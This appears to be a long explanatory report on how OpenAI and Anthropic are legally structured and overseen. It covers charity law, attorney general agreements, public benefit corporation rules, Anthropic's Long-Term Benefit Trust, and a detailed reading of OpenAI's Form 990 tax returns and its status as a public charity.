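# What charity filings, attorney general agreements and public-benefit-corporation rules reveal about OpenAI and Anthropic

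## The legal forms of OpenAI and Anthropic, and who oversees each

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence developers best known for the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have legal forms that are rare among companies of their size. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of its board. Both businesses are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose stated in the charter alongside the stockholders' financial interests.

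These forms bring duties of disclosure and supervision that an ordinary company does not have. Two tests help in judging them. The first is what an outsider can read, meaning someone with no shares or inside contacts, such as a journalist or a user of the product. The second is who has the legal power to make the organisation act differently after it breaks a promise. An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on the other. Anyone may read a charity's tax return, but a reader who finds something wrong in it can usually do little more than write to an official. A large stockholder in a public benefit corporation may be able to sue over a matter that the public never hears about.

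### Charities, and why the public cannot sue them

In American law, a charity is an organisation that serves a public purpose, such as education or scientific research, and has no owners to pay profits to. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities from income tax. In exchange, most must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and show it to anyone who asks.

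The tax code divides charities into two classes. A public charity usually has broad financial support from the public or does work that qualifies it automatically, such as running a school or a hospital. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and it faces stricter rules on how much it must pay out, how much of a business it may own and how it may deal with insiders. The limit on business holdings would be a serious constraint on a charity that owns about a quarter of a very large company.

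Nobody owns a charity, so it can be unclear who may act on its behalf. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a ruling from Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned a small foundation with no stockholders or members, whose founder was its only director. After he died, his widow gave about $80,000 of the foundation's money to other charities, then asked the court to treat her as director from the date of those gifts. Wright recommended against it because she was neither a director nor a member. Unlike shares, membership does not pass to an estate unless the charity's own rules provide for it. Wright also quoted an older Delaware rule that donors have no standing over the use of money they have already given. Delaware's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, routinely takes part in such cases to protect the beneficiaries, and did so here.

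Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. If a plaintiff lacks it, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the complaint is true. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, six residents, including donors and a former trustee, sued over the alleged diversion of millions of dollars from the local hospital's charitable assets. The judge dismissed the claim for lack of standing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity*. A trial court also found that students, alumni donors and a donor's heir lacked standing to sue Yale University, according to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law-school text.

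The usual explanation is that a charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite group of people. The California Supreme Court reasoned in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that such people cannot enforce the charity's purposes themselves, and that there is seldom anyone else willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit. The attorney general therefore represents the public, a practice that goes back to the early common law. The legal scholar Brody writes that every state attorney general has this role, and traces it to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country.

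Brody also points out that a charity's founders and funders often choose a limited class of people for it to serve. OpenAI's founders, however, chose everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and Attorney General Kathy Jennings as their representative. Someone who relies on ChatGPT, or loses a job to it, is thus a beneficiary of the charity, but that status gives them no right to sue. The Delaware attorney general, elected by the voters of one small state, has that right on their behalf.

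California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI is headquartered in the state. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. According to the *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, charities must also register with the office within 30 days of first receiving property.

An attorney general is an imperfect substitute for a plaintiff with something at stake. The *Holt* court observed that the attorney general may never learn of misconduct, and may find lawsuits too burdensome unless the harm to the public is serious. In that case, three trustees of an osteopathic college had sued the other 23, alleging that they were diverting the college's assets from its charitable purpose. The attorney general had declined to act because he thought the changes would not hurt the public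 interest. The court held that this was the wrong test, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, whatever other good they might do. It saw no reason why responsible insiders should not sue as well, so in California a dissenting director is another possible plaintiff.

The Delaware Supreme Court addressed the same difficulty in 1991 in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a dispute over a family foundation's sale of stock. The attorney general complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law nevertheless puts the burden on that official. When directors have a personal interest in a charity's deal and no independent committee has approved it, an attorney general who fails to challenge the deal in effect ratifies it for the beneficiaries. The court also declined to apply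 trust law, which almost forbids trustees to deal with themselves, and instead applied company law, which allows such a deal if it is fair. The OpenAI Foundation is also a Delaware corporation, and most of its directors sit on the board of the company it controls, so both parts of the ruling could matter to it.

Attorneys general also have investigative powers that apply to any company, whether or not a charity is involved. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was using such powers to investigate OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

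### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, and Anthropic are PBCs in this sense, and both aim to make money for their stockholders. In California, "public benefit corporation" instead means a kind of nonprofit.

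The PBC form mostly changes what directors are free to do. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis says, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders because the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. The directors of a PBC could have weighed their other concerns against the price.

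A PBC's directors owe no duty to the people its public benefit is supposed to reach, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests. The company must report on its public benefit at least once every two years, but only to stockholders. Anthropic's leaders saw a gap here, explaining in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but neither makes them accountable to it nor gives them an incentive to act in its interest.

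Their remedy was a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so nobody has a personal right to sue, much as in a charity. Delaware lets the drafters name an enforcer in the trust's founding document, which gives them a large say in who polices the trust. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a court appoints an enforcer if the document names nobody or the last enforcer drops out.

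### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has gone through three stages. It began in 2015 as a single Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., with no stockholders and a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area) benefits all of humanity.

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring products to users. The subsidiary was called "capped-profit" because investors' returns were limited. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed and controlled the business ever since. But the change left outsiders with less information, because although the charity still had to file its public return, the work was moving into a private company with no duty to publish accounts.

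The move to the third stage was contentious. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer oversee the business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California later agreed, on conditions, not to object. On 28 October 2025 the chair of the board announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation and the business had become OpenAI Group PBC.

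At that date the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate security, Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), known here as the California memorandum, this control lasts as long as the Foundation holds that stock. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, but their point follows from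 the terms of the stock.

It is less clear whether this amounts to independent control, because the two boards have nearly the same members. By October 2026, just two of the Foundation's 11 directors sat only on the nonprofit board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale, which would add public investors (AP, 2026). Aguilar and Bracy expect the sale to be the first in which a 501(c)(3) charity takes public a company it controls.

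### Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement has fewer layers. There is one company, a Delaware PBC, whose charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Beside it stands the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, sets out how the votes divide. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on other matters that go to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors. (Anthropic has a Class N stock as well. It has nothing to do with OpenAI's and normally carries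 no vote.)

The trust needs a board committee's consent to complete its majority. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the last, subject to the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general represents the people its stated purpose is supposed to serve. Only private parties can enforce the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it as the company's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that these parties are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The company can therefore take to court the trustees who are supposed to keep it in check.

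Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said the company was on course to become the most valuable PBC. Earlier listed PBCs, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. The listing may matter more to outsiders than the PBC form, because a listed company must publish its finances and describe its risks. Gadinis told Ortutay that he expected "a lot more information" as a result.

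### Who reports to whom

| Entity | Document | Who receives it | Who can enforce the duties behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Form 990, yearly | The IRS, and anyone who asks | The IRS on tax rules; the attorneys general of Delaware and California on charitable purpose |
| OpenAI Group | Benefit statement, at least every two years | Its stockholders | Stockholders, who need 2% of the shares to sue over the balancing duty; the Foundation, by replacing directors |
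| Anthropic | Benefit statement, at least every two years | Its stockholders | Stockholders, who need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue over the balancing duty; the trust, by replacing the directors it elects |
| Anthropic | S-1 and later securities filings | The SEC and the public | The SEC, and investors under securities law |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No public filing | Nobody | Anthropic, and groups of long-term stockholders |

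The entry for the trust relies on *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The post dates from shortly before the S-1, when the trust agreement was not public either. Outsiders can therefore learn less about the trust than about the other bodies, although it has the most direct responsibility for Anthropic's public purpose.

AI developers that are ordinary companies, such as Google and Meta, don't have to file a Form 990 for the business or issue a benefit statement, and no attorney general supervises them as charities. As listed companies, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, file securities reports, as Anthropic now does. Google also voluntarily publishes updates on responsible AI. When it went public in 2004, its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

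## OpenAI's Form 990 tax returns from 2016 to 2025

OpenAI's charity has filed ten annual returns on Form 990, one for each year from 2016 to 2025. The first three describe a research laboratory in detail, including the pay of individual scientists and the cost of cloud computing. In 2019 the research moved into a for-profit subsidiary. The charity reported between $14 million and $32 million in assets on each of the next six returns, and about $167 billion on the tenth.

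### Filing, inspection and penalties

The form's full title is *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Every filer completes the same twelve-page core, which includes a checklist that determines which lettered schedules it must attach. An officer signs under penalty of perjury. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit filings, an organisation may use a shorter form if it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. OpenAI's charity had only $11,728 in revenue in 2021, but it had to file the full form because it had $20 million in assets.

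OpenAI's return is due on 15 May, the fifteenth day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, and any filer can get six more months by asking. OpenAI has used the full extension at least twice. Its chief operating officer signed the return for 2018 on 15 November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page built from that return's raw data. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, the Monday after a deadline that fell on a Saturday. By then, events from the end of 2024 were ten and a half months old, and those from the start of the year were more than twenty-two months old. For instance, the charity formed its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee the safety of OpenAI's models, in May 2024, but this did not appear in a tax return until a year and a half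 later.

Section 6104 of the tax code gives the public the right to inspect a charity's last three years of returns and its original application for tax exemption. The charity must also supply copies for a modest fee unless it has put them online. A public charity may remove its donors' names from the copy it shows. The IRS also releases the returns, which is how ProPublica gets them. California also requires an annual report. Registration papers for OpenAI (2017) require the charity to file it, with a copy of the federal form, within four months and fifteen days after the end of its accounting year.

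The fines for filing a return late or withholding it from the public are small. Section 6652 of the code sets the penalty for a late return at $20 a day, up to $10,000 or 5% of gross receipts, whichever is less. An organisation with gross receipts above $1 million pays $100 a day, up to $50,000. The IRS adjusts these sums for inflation. OpenAI's charity reported gross receipts of $691,271 for 2024, so it fell in the lower band, even though it controlled one of the world's most valuable private companies. A charity that fails to show someone a return pays $20 a day, up to $10,000 for each return, and a further $5,000 if the failure is wilful. A charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

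Only the IRS can impose these penalties, and tax secrecy rules prevent it from telling anyone who complains about a return what it did in response.

### The mission statement

Organisations describe their mission or most significant activities on the first line of the form's summary. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares what OpenAI wrote there in each return up to 2024. The nine returns contain six different wordings.

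| Return for | Wording on safety | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version, with a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 and 2019 | Same | OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness |
| 2020 | Same | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaced "digital intelligence" |
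| 2022 and 2023 | Same, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Nothing of substance |
| 2024 | None | OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence |

The sentence that remained in 2024 gives the mission as being to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The returns used "safe" from 2016 to describe the technology OpenAI wanted to help build, but "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly wrote that "safely" had been in every return until it was removed. The headline also overcounts the changes by one, since there were six wordings and therefore five changes.

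The 2024 return also mentions safety outside the mission line. On the page after the summary, in the account of the year's achievements, OpenAI refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which is nearly word for word what it had just cut from the mission line. The same account covers the Safety and Security Committee, research on training models to follow written safety rules, and two papers on testing models by attacking them.

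Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, was the first to notice the deletion. Gioino quotes his worry that, because neither the charity's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it "rephrased" the mission and that the new words serve the same goal.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California say that the mission in the charity's charter did not change. This is compatible with the edits, because the charter and the tax return are separate documents. A Delaware corporation's charter is its certificate of incorporation, which changes only when the corporation files an amendment with the state. It sets the purpose that the directors must serve and that an attorney general can enforce. The mission line on Form 990 is a summary that management writes each year. The audit committee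 of OpenAI's board approves the return, but nobody outside has to agree to the wording. (OpenAI also has a set of published principles called the Charter, from 2018, which is a third document.)

The 2024 return offers some support for the attorneys general. Filers must describe significant changes to their governing documents since the previous return, and the only one OpenAI described was its change of name on 28 October 2025. If the charter's mission did stay the same, it also lacked the word "safely" in 2022 and 2023, so the deletion removed nothing that an attorney general could have enforced as the charity's purpose.

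The mission line still matters because, as Willison points out, the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. It is also evidence of how OpenAI's leaders wanted to describe their purpose at the time. Although the return covers 2024, Altman signed it three weeks after the restructuring, and its new mission sentence closely matches the one in Taylor's restructuring announcement.

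The same edit also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every Form 990 since 2016. This deletion is easier to connect to a change in the business, because the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns.

### What the charity spent and whom it paid

In 2016 the charity ran the laboratory itself, so its tax return shows how the laboratory spent its money. The raw data, which Siviq republishes, show 52 employees and total spending of $11.2 million, including $7.1 million on pay and benefits and $2.3 million on cloud computing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, received $1.9 million, about a sixth of OpenAI's spending that year. Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, received $808,243. Google and Facebook, which were hiring from the same small pool of people, did not have to publish what they paid individual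 researchers.

By 2018 the charity had 113 employees and was spending $51.5 million a year. Its tax return listed well-paid staff, including Dario Amodei, then research director and now chief executive of Anthropic, who earned $384,167. The return also disclosed a $103,000 bill from a security contractor. OpenAI listed among its achievements a robot hand that could manipulate objects and a system that beat strong human players at the video game Dota 2.

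Then most of the detail went. The figures below come from ProPublica.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.7 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $10.5 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $25.9 million |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $31.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.5 million | $13.0 million | $21.4 million |
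| 2021 | $11,728 | $1.4 million | $20.0 million |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1.3 million | $18.8 million |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | $2.9 million | $22.7 million |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $7.8 million | $14.7 million |

The charity's spending fell by 94% in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. The charity reported ordinary salaries of minus $1.26 million, presumably because the subsidiary took over costs that the charity had already booked. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the charity's revenue was $44,485, nearly all of it investment income.

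The returns are a useful check on OpenAI's public statements about its early funding. When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI said that backers had committed $1 billion. The returns show about $138 million in contributions over the nine years to 2024, 94% of which arrived by the end of 2019. They give the total for each year but don't identify the donors.

A charity must report what its officers and directors earn from companies connected to it, and after 2019 the column for these related organisations is the most informative part of the pay table. In 2024 the charity itself paid only one person, its treasurer and secretary, who received $12,933. Related companies paid the people in the table almost $1.6 million. Altman received $65,638 from them, plus $48,036 in other compensation. The eight other directors received between $53,494 and $143,702 each, for an average of five hours a week.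 None of the outside directors had received anything in 2023.

The business therefore pays the fees of the directors who oversee it on the charity's behalf. OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent in 2024, which the form's instructions allow because they disregard reasonable fees for board service. A director listed as independent may still receive fees from the company.

Salary is also a small part of how technology companies reward people. According to a note in the 2024 return, three of the people on the pay list took part in an equity arrangement in which a related company issued them a share of future profits. The note doesn't name them and, following a standard tax rule, values these interests at zero on the day the company granted them. The interests could have been worth a great deal by the time Altman signed the return, but the return would not show it.

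### Dealings with insiders

Schedule L covers transactions between a charity and the people who run or fund it, including loans, grants, business deals and payments above fair value. ProPublica flags such transactions in OpenAI's returns for 2016 and 2017, but not in any later return.

The early ones seem to have been loans to the charity. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI listed a $10 million loan from Altman when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. The return for that year includes a non-cash gift of $3,784,637, valued by loan balance. The amount is exactly $3.75 million plus the $34,637 in interest that the charity recorded for the year, which suggests that a lender forgave a debt and the charity counted it as a donation. The figures don't show whether the debt was part of Altman's loan. The charity still owed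 officers or directors about $3 million at the start of 2018, and nothing by the end of that year.

On the 2024 return, OpenAI answered "No" to every question about insider dealings. These answers offer limited reassurance because the questions concern deals with the charity, which by then did little except give grants. If an operating company bought services from a firm in which a director held shares, the deal would normally fall outside Schedule L. Filers also do not have to list their directors' outside investments, and some of those held by OpenAI's directors became public only through the Musk v. Altman trial. Directors' completed conflict-of-interest forms are private, but the return records that OpenAI has a written conflict-of-interest policy, that directors fill in a disclosure form every year, and that the audit committee oversees the process.

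The same return contains a contradiction about joint ventures. A charity that takes part in a joint venture with a taxable company must state whether it followed a written policy for protecting its exempt status. OpenAI answered "Yes", but in its explanation at the back it wrote that it had no written joint-venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries. Instead, it relied on keeping control of them and on requiring their governing documents to put the charitable purpose ahead of maximising other participants' profits. Those protections may be sound, but the "Yes" is misleading without the explanation.

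### Grants

The form covers grants best. Filers must name each domestic organisation that received more than $5,000 and give the amount and purpose. OpenAI's list for 2024 has 22 entries, which add up to the $7,610,333 total it reported.

About 65% of the money, $4.9 million, went to research listed on the return as "Superalignment", which is work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Thirteen institutions shared it. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received the most, $950,000 each. The largest grant overall was $1 million to Meridian Prime for an AI safety fund. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, received $333,333. Other recipients included Khan Academy, for a tutoring program in school districts, and Operation Hope, for research on economic opportunity.

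A journalist can use such a list to check which academics and campaigners receive money from OpenAI, but it covers only the charity's grants. If an operating company pays for research at a university, the payment doesn't have to appear in any public return. OpenAI says little about how it supervises grants, writing that it "may require" a recipient to sign an agreement or send reports. The return gives no results for any grant.

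### Related companies and the gaps in Schedule R

Control of a business was the most valuable thing the charity had in 2024. OpenAI's Schedule R, the part of Form 990 that covers such businesses, is essentially a list of names and addresses.

The 2024 list starts with OpenAI GP LLC, which the charity controls directly and which tax law treats as part of the charity. Next come three partnerships (OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global and Aestas) and nine corporations, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan and the United Kingdom and a Toronto company called Summerlight Technologies. Every entry has the same description, "Research and Technology". Another column gives each company's direct controlling entity, so readers can work out which entity controls which.

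Schedule R also has columns for the charity's share of each company's income, its share of the assets and its percentage of ownership. OpenAI left them blank. On its 2021 Schedule R, it had also left the income and assets of OpenAI GP LLC blank. OpenAI explained in a note at the end of the 2024 filing that the charity had "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies. The charity was also entitled to all profits above the caps on investors and employees, and it was allocated no income or loss for the year.

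The charity answered "Yes" when asked whether related companies had performed services for it, shared facilities with it and reimbursed it for expenses, but it left the table for the amounts empty. This does not necessarily break the filing rules, because the instructions exempt some kinds of transaction and require others to be reported only above a minimum amount.

The return uses "control" in two senses. In describing its achievements, OpenAI takes credit for work done "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". Yet it answered "No" to whether it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. The two answers are compatible because that section defines control by ownership, generally of more than half the stock or profits, and the charity could appoint the people in charge without owning that much. A reader who doesn't know the tax definition could easily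 take the "No" to mean that the charity had lost control of the business.

The returns for 2019 to 2024 are therefore nearly useless as accounts of OpenAI's work. The charity reported $4,433 in contributions for 2024. Gioino reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that year, which went to the business. The return does not give the company's revenue, staff numbers or spending on computing. It records that the Safety and Security Committee spent 90 days preparing recommendations in five areas and that OpenAI adopted them, but it does not include the recommendations or show whether the committee ever delayed a model.

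OpenAI stated on the return that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the charity's own 2024 financial statements but had not audited them. It also stated that no audited group accounts included the charity.

This was far from what OpenAI had told the IRS in 2016. According to an AP story carried by ABC News, OpenAI stated in its application that year that it did not plan joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". A charity may change its plans after applying, but it must still meet its reporting duties.

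### The refusal to release governing documents

In Part VI of the form, filers also state whether they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" in its 2016 return, and used the same words in its 2018 *Schedule O*, where filers give written explanations.

In January 2024, Wired reported that it had requested the documents and that OpenAI had refused, saying that its policy had changed. OpenAI provided only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations. The board had dismissed and reinstated Altman two months earlier, and many people wanted to know what rules governed it. In its 2024 return, OpenAI changed its answer on the same line to "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

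The refusal probably broke no federal tax rule. A filer must let people inspect its returns and its application for exemption, but on this line of the form it only describes its own practice. OpenAI's earlier answer amounted to a voluntary promise, which Wired had no legal means to enforce. The IRS could in principle have asked whether OpenAI's earlier answers were true when it gave them, but that would not have produced the documents.

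Some of this material was available elsewhere. Delaware sells copies of any corporation's charter, and the charity's 2017 bylaws are public along with its California registration papers. The tax return also gives some of the information found in bylaws. In 2024, OpenAI explained there that the charity's "members", who elect the directors, are the directors themselves, so no outside group votes on who runs the charity. The members also approve changes to the governing documents and certain major transactions. The refusal mattered most for the conflict-of-interest policy and the full financial statements, which have no such public source.

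### The return for 2025

The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 return at the start of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation valued its interests in the company at about $167 billion as of 31 December 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, notes that this total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

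Twelve months earlier the charity had reported total assets of $14.7 million and, after debts, net assets of $14 million. At the end of 2024 it already controlled OpenAI and had a claim on all profits above the caps, but its balance sheet showed nothing under investments. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced that claim with shares, which have a price, and this accounts for nearly all of the more than ten-thousandfold increase on paper. Anyone relying on the earlier returns could not have known that the charity owned something so valuable, or judged whether 26% of the company was a fair exchange for it, which was among the main questions in the attorneys general's review.

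In his announcement, Taylor put the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion and mentioned additional ownership once the company's valuation reached a milestone, but he didn't say what the addition was worth. The $26.8 billion figure in the new return appears to be the value of that right. Neither sum is money the Foundation can spend. To get cash from its OpenAI shares, it has to sell some or wait for dividends, and the shares had no public market at the time.

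The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, over five times as much as in 2024 and about 0.025% of its year-end assets. Private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% a year, but this rule does not apply to public charities such as the Foundation. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the Foundation received its shares only at the end of October. The return mainly confirmed grants that had already been announced. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) had reported the announcement of $40.5 million for 208 organisations a year before the return became public.

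IT之家 reports that by the time the figures for 2025 came out, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the preceding eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. If OpenAI again uses its full extension, the list of who received that money in 2026 will not be due until November 2027.

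## Whether the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity or a private foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation files its tax returns as a public charity. As a private foundation, it would have to spend about 5% of its investments on charity every year, give up much of its control over OpenAI Group and avoid most dealings with its own directors. After the restructuring of October 2025, some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. The figures on OpenAI's 2024 return support her conclusion, because the test OpenAI uses depends on where a charity's income comes from rather than what its shares are worth.

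### The rules for private foundations

Congress created most of these rules in 1969, out of concern that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little away. A foundation or insider that breaks a rule owes a tax, and a second, usually much larger tax if nobody corrects the breach in time.

| Subject | Tax code section | Rule | First tax | Second tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
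| Payout | 4942 | Spend about 5% of investment assets on charity each year | 30% of the shortfall | 100% |
| Business holdings | 4943 | Together with insiders, hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock | 10% of the excess | 200% |
| Self-dealing | 4941 | No sales, loans or leases between the foundation and its insiders | 10% of the amount for each year, paid by the insider | 200% |
| Risky investments | 4944 | No investments that endanger the charitable work | 10% of the investment | 25% |
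| Forbidden spending | 4945 | No lobbying, among other things | 20% of the amount | 100% |

Directors who knowingly approve a breach of the last three rules can owe tax personally. Private foundations also pay a 1.39% tax under section 4940 on their net investment income, including gains on shares they sell.

Public charities have looser versions of some of these rules. Under section 4958, an insider who deals with a public charity owes tax only on the amount they received above fair value. An insider of a private foundation can owe tax even if the price was fair, although reasonable pay for personal services is allowed. Treasury regulations extend the self-dealing ban to deals between insiders and a business that the foundation controls. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, a contract between OpenAI Group and a firm mostly owned by one of the Foundation's directors could be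 self-dealing.

A public charity may also do a limited amount of lobbying, but a private foundation generally may not. OpenAI answered "Yes" on its 2024 return when asked whether the charity had lobbied or had chosen a particular set of limits on lobbying.

The limit on business holdings would cause OpenAI the most trouble. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation may generally hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. If the limit were applied to the Foundation's 26% share of OpenAI Group's equity, the Foundation would have to dispose of at least six percentage points. Those six points were worth about $32 billion at the end of 2025, and the first tax on them would be $3.2 billion.

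However, the regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. The Foundation's Class N stock gives it all of that power, so it would count as holding 100% of the voting stock. Selling ordinary shares would not change that. To comply, the Foundation would have to give up most of its power to elect the company's directors. The code allows five years to dispose of holdings received as gifts, and the IRS can add another five in unusually large and complex cases. It is unclear whether a charity that got its shares through a restructuring would have the same grace period.

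Reclassification would also change what the public can read. A private foundation files Form 990-PF, which carries the same fines for lateness as Form 990. It must disclose its donors' names, list its investments, calculate its required payout and list grants it has approved but not yet paid. A Form 990-PF for 2023 would have shown, for example, who gave OpenAI's charity $5 million that year. But the form has no equivalent of Form 990's governance questions, its schedule of related companies or its column for pay from those companies. Much of what OpenAI's returns revealed after 2019 came from those parts.

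### How OpenAI passes the public support test

OpenAI's charity bases its status on its funding and not on the kind of work it does. On its 2024 return, it completed the part for organisations that normally receive a substantial part of their support from government or the general public, under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi). The IRS manual for its staff calls the main version of this the mechanical test. At least a third of the charity's support over five years must come from the public. OpenAI's calculation for 2020 to 2024 went as follows:

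1. Add up the gifts. OpenAI had received $7,693,730.
2. Subtract anything a single donor gave beyond 2% of total support, which was about $177,000 in this case. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. OpenAI subtracted nothing.
3. Add investment income to the gifts to get total support. OpenAI's investment income was $1,175,096, for a total of $8,868,826.
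4. Divide the public's share by the total. The result was 86.75%, far above the required third.

The zero in the second step is surprising because nearly all the gifts arrived in 2020 and 2023, and it would have taken at least 44 ordinary donors to give that much without anyone exceeding the limit. More probably, much of the money came through other public charities, which include the sponsors of donor-advised funds, accounts that let wealthy people give through an intermediary. The return doesn't identify the donors, so an outsider can't tell how broad OpenAI's public support was.

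The Foundation's shares have almost no effect on this calculation. A rise in an asset's value does not count as support, and the form excludes gains from selling capital assets. The Foundation also has a good argument that the shares were not a gift, because it gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for them.

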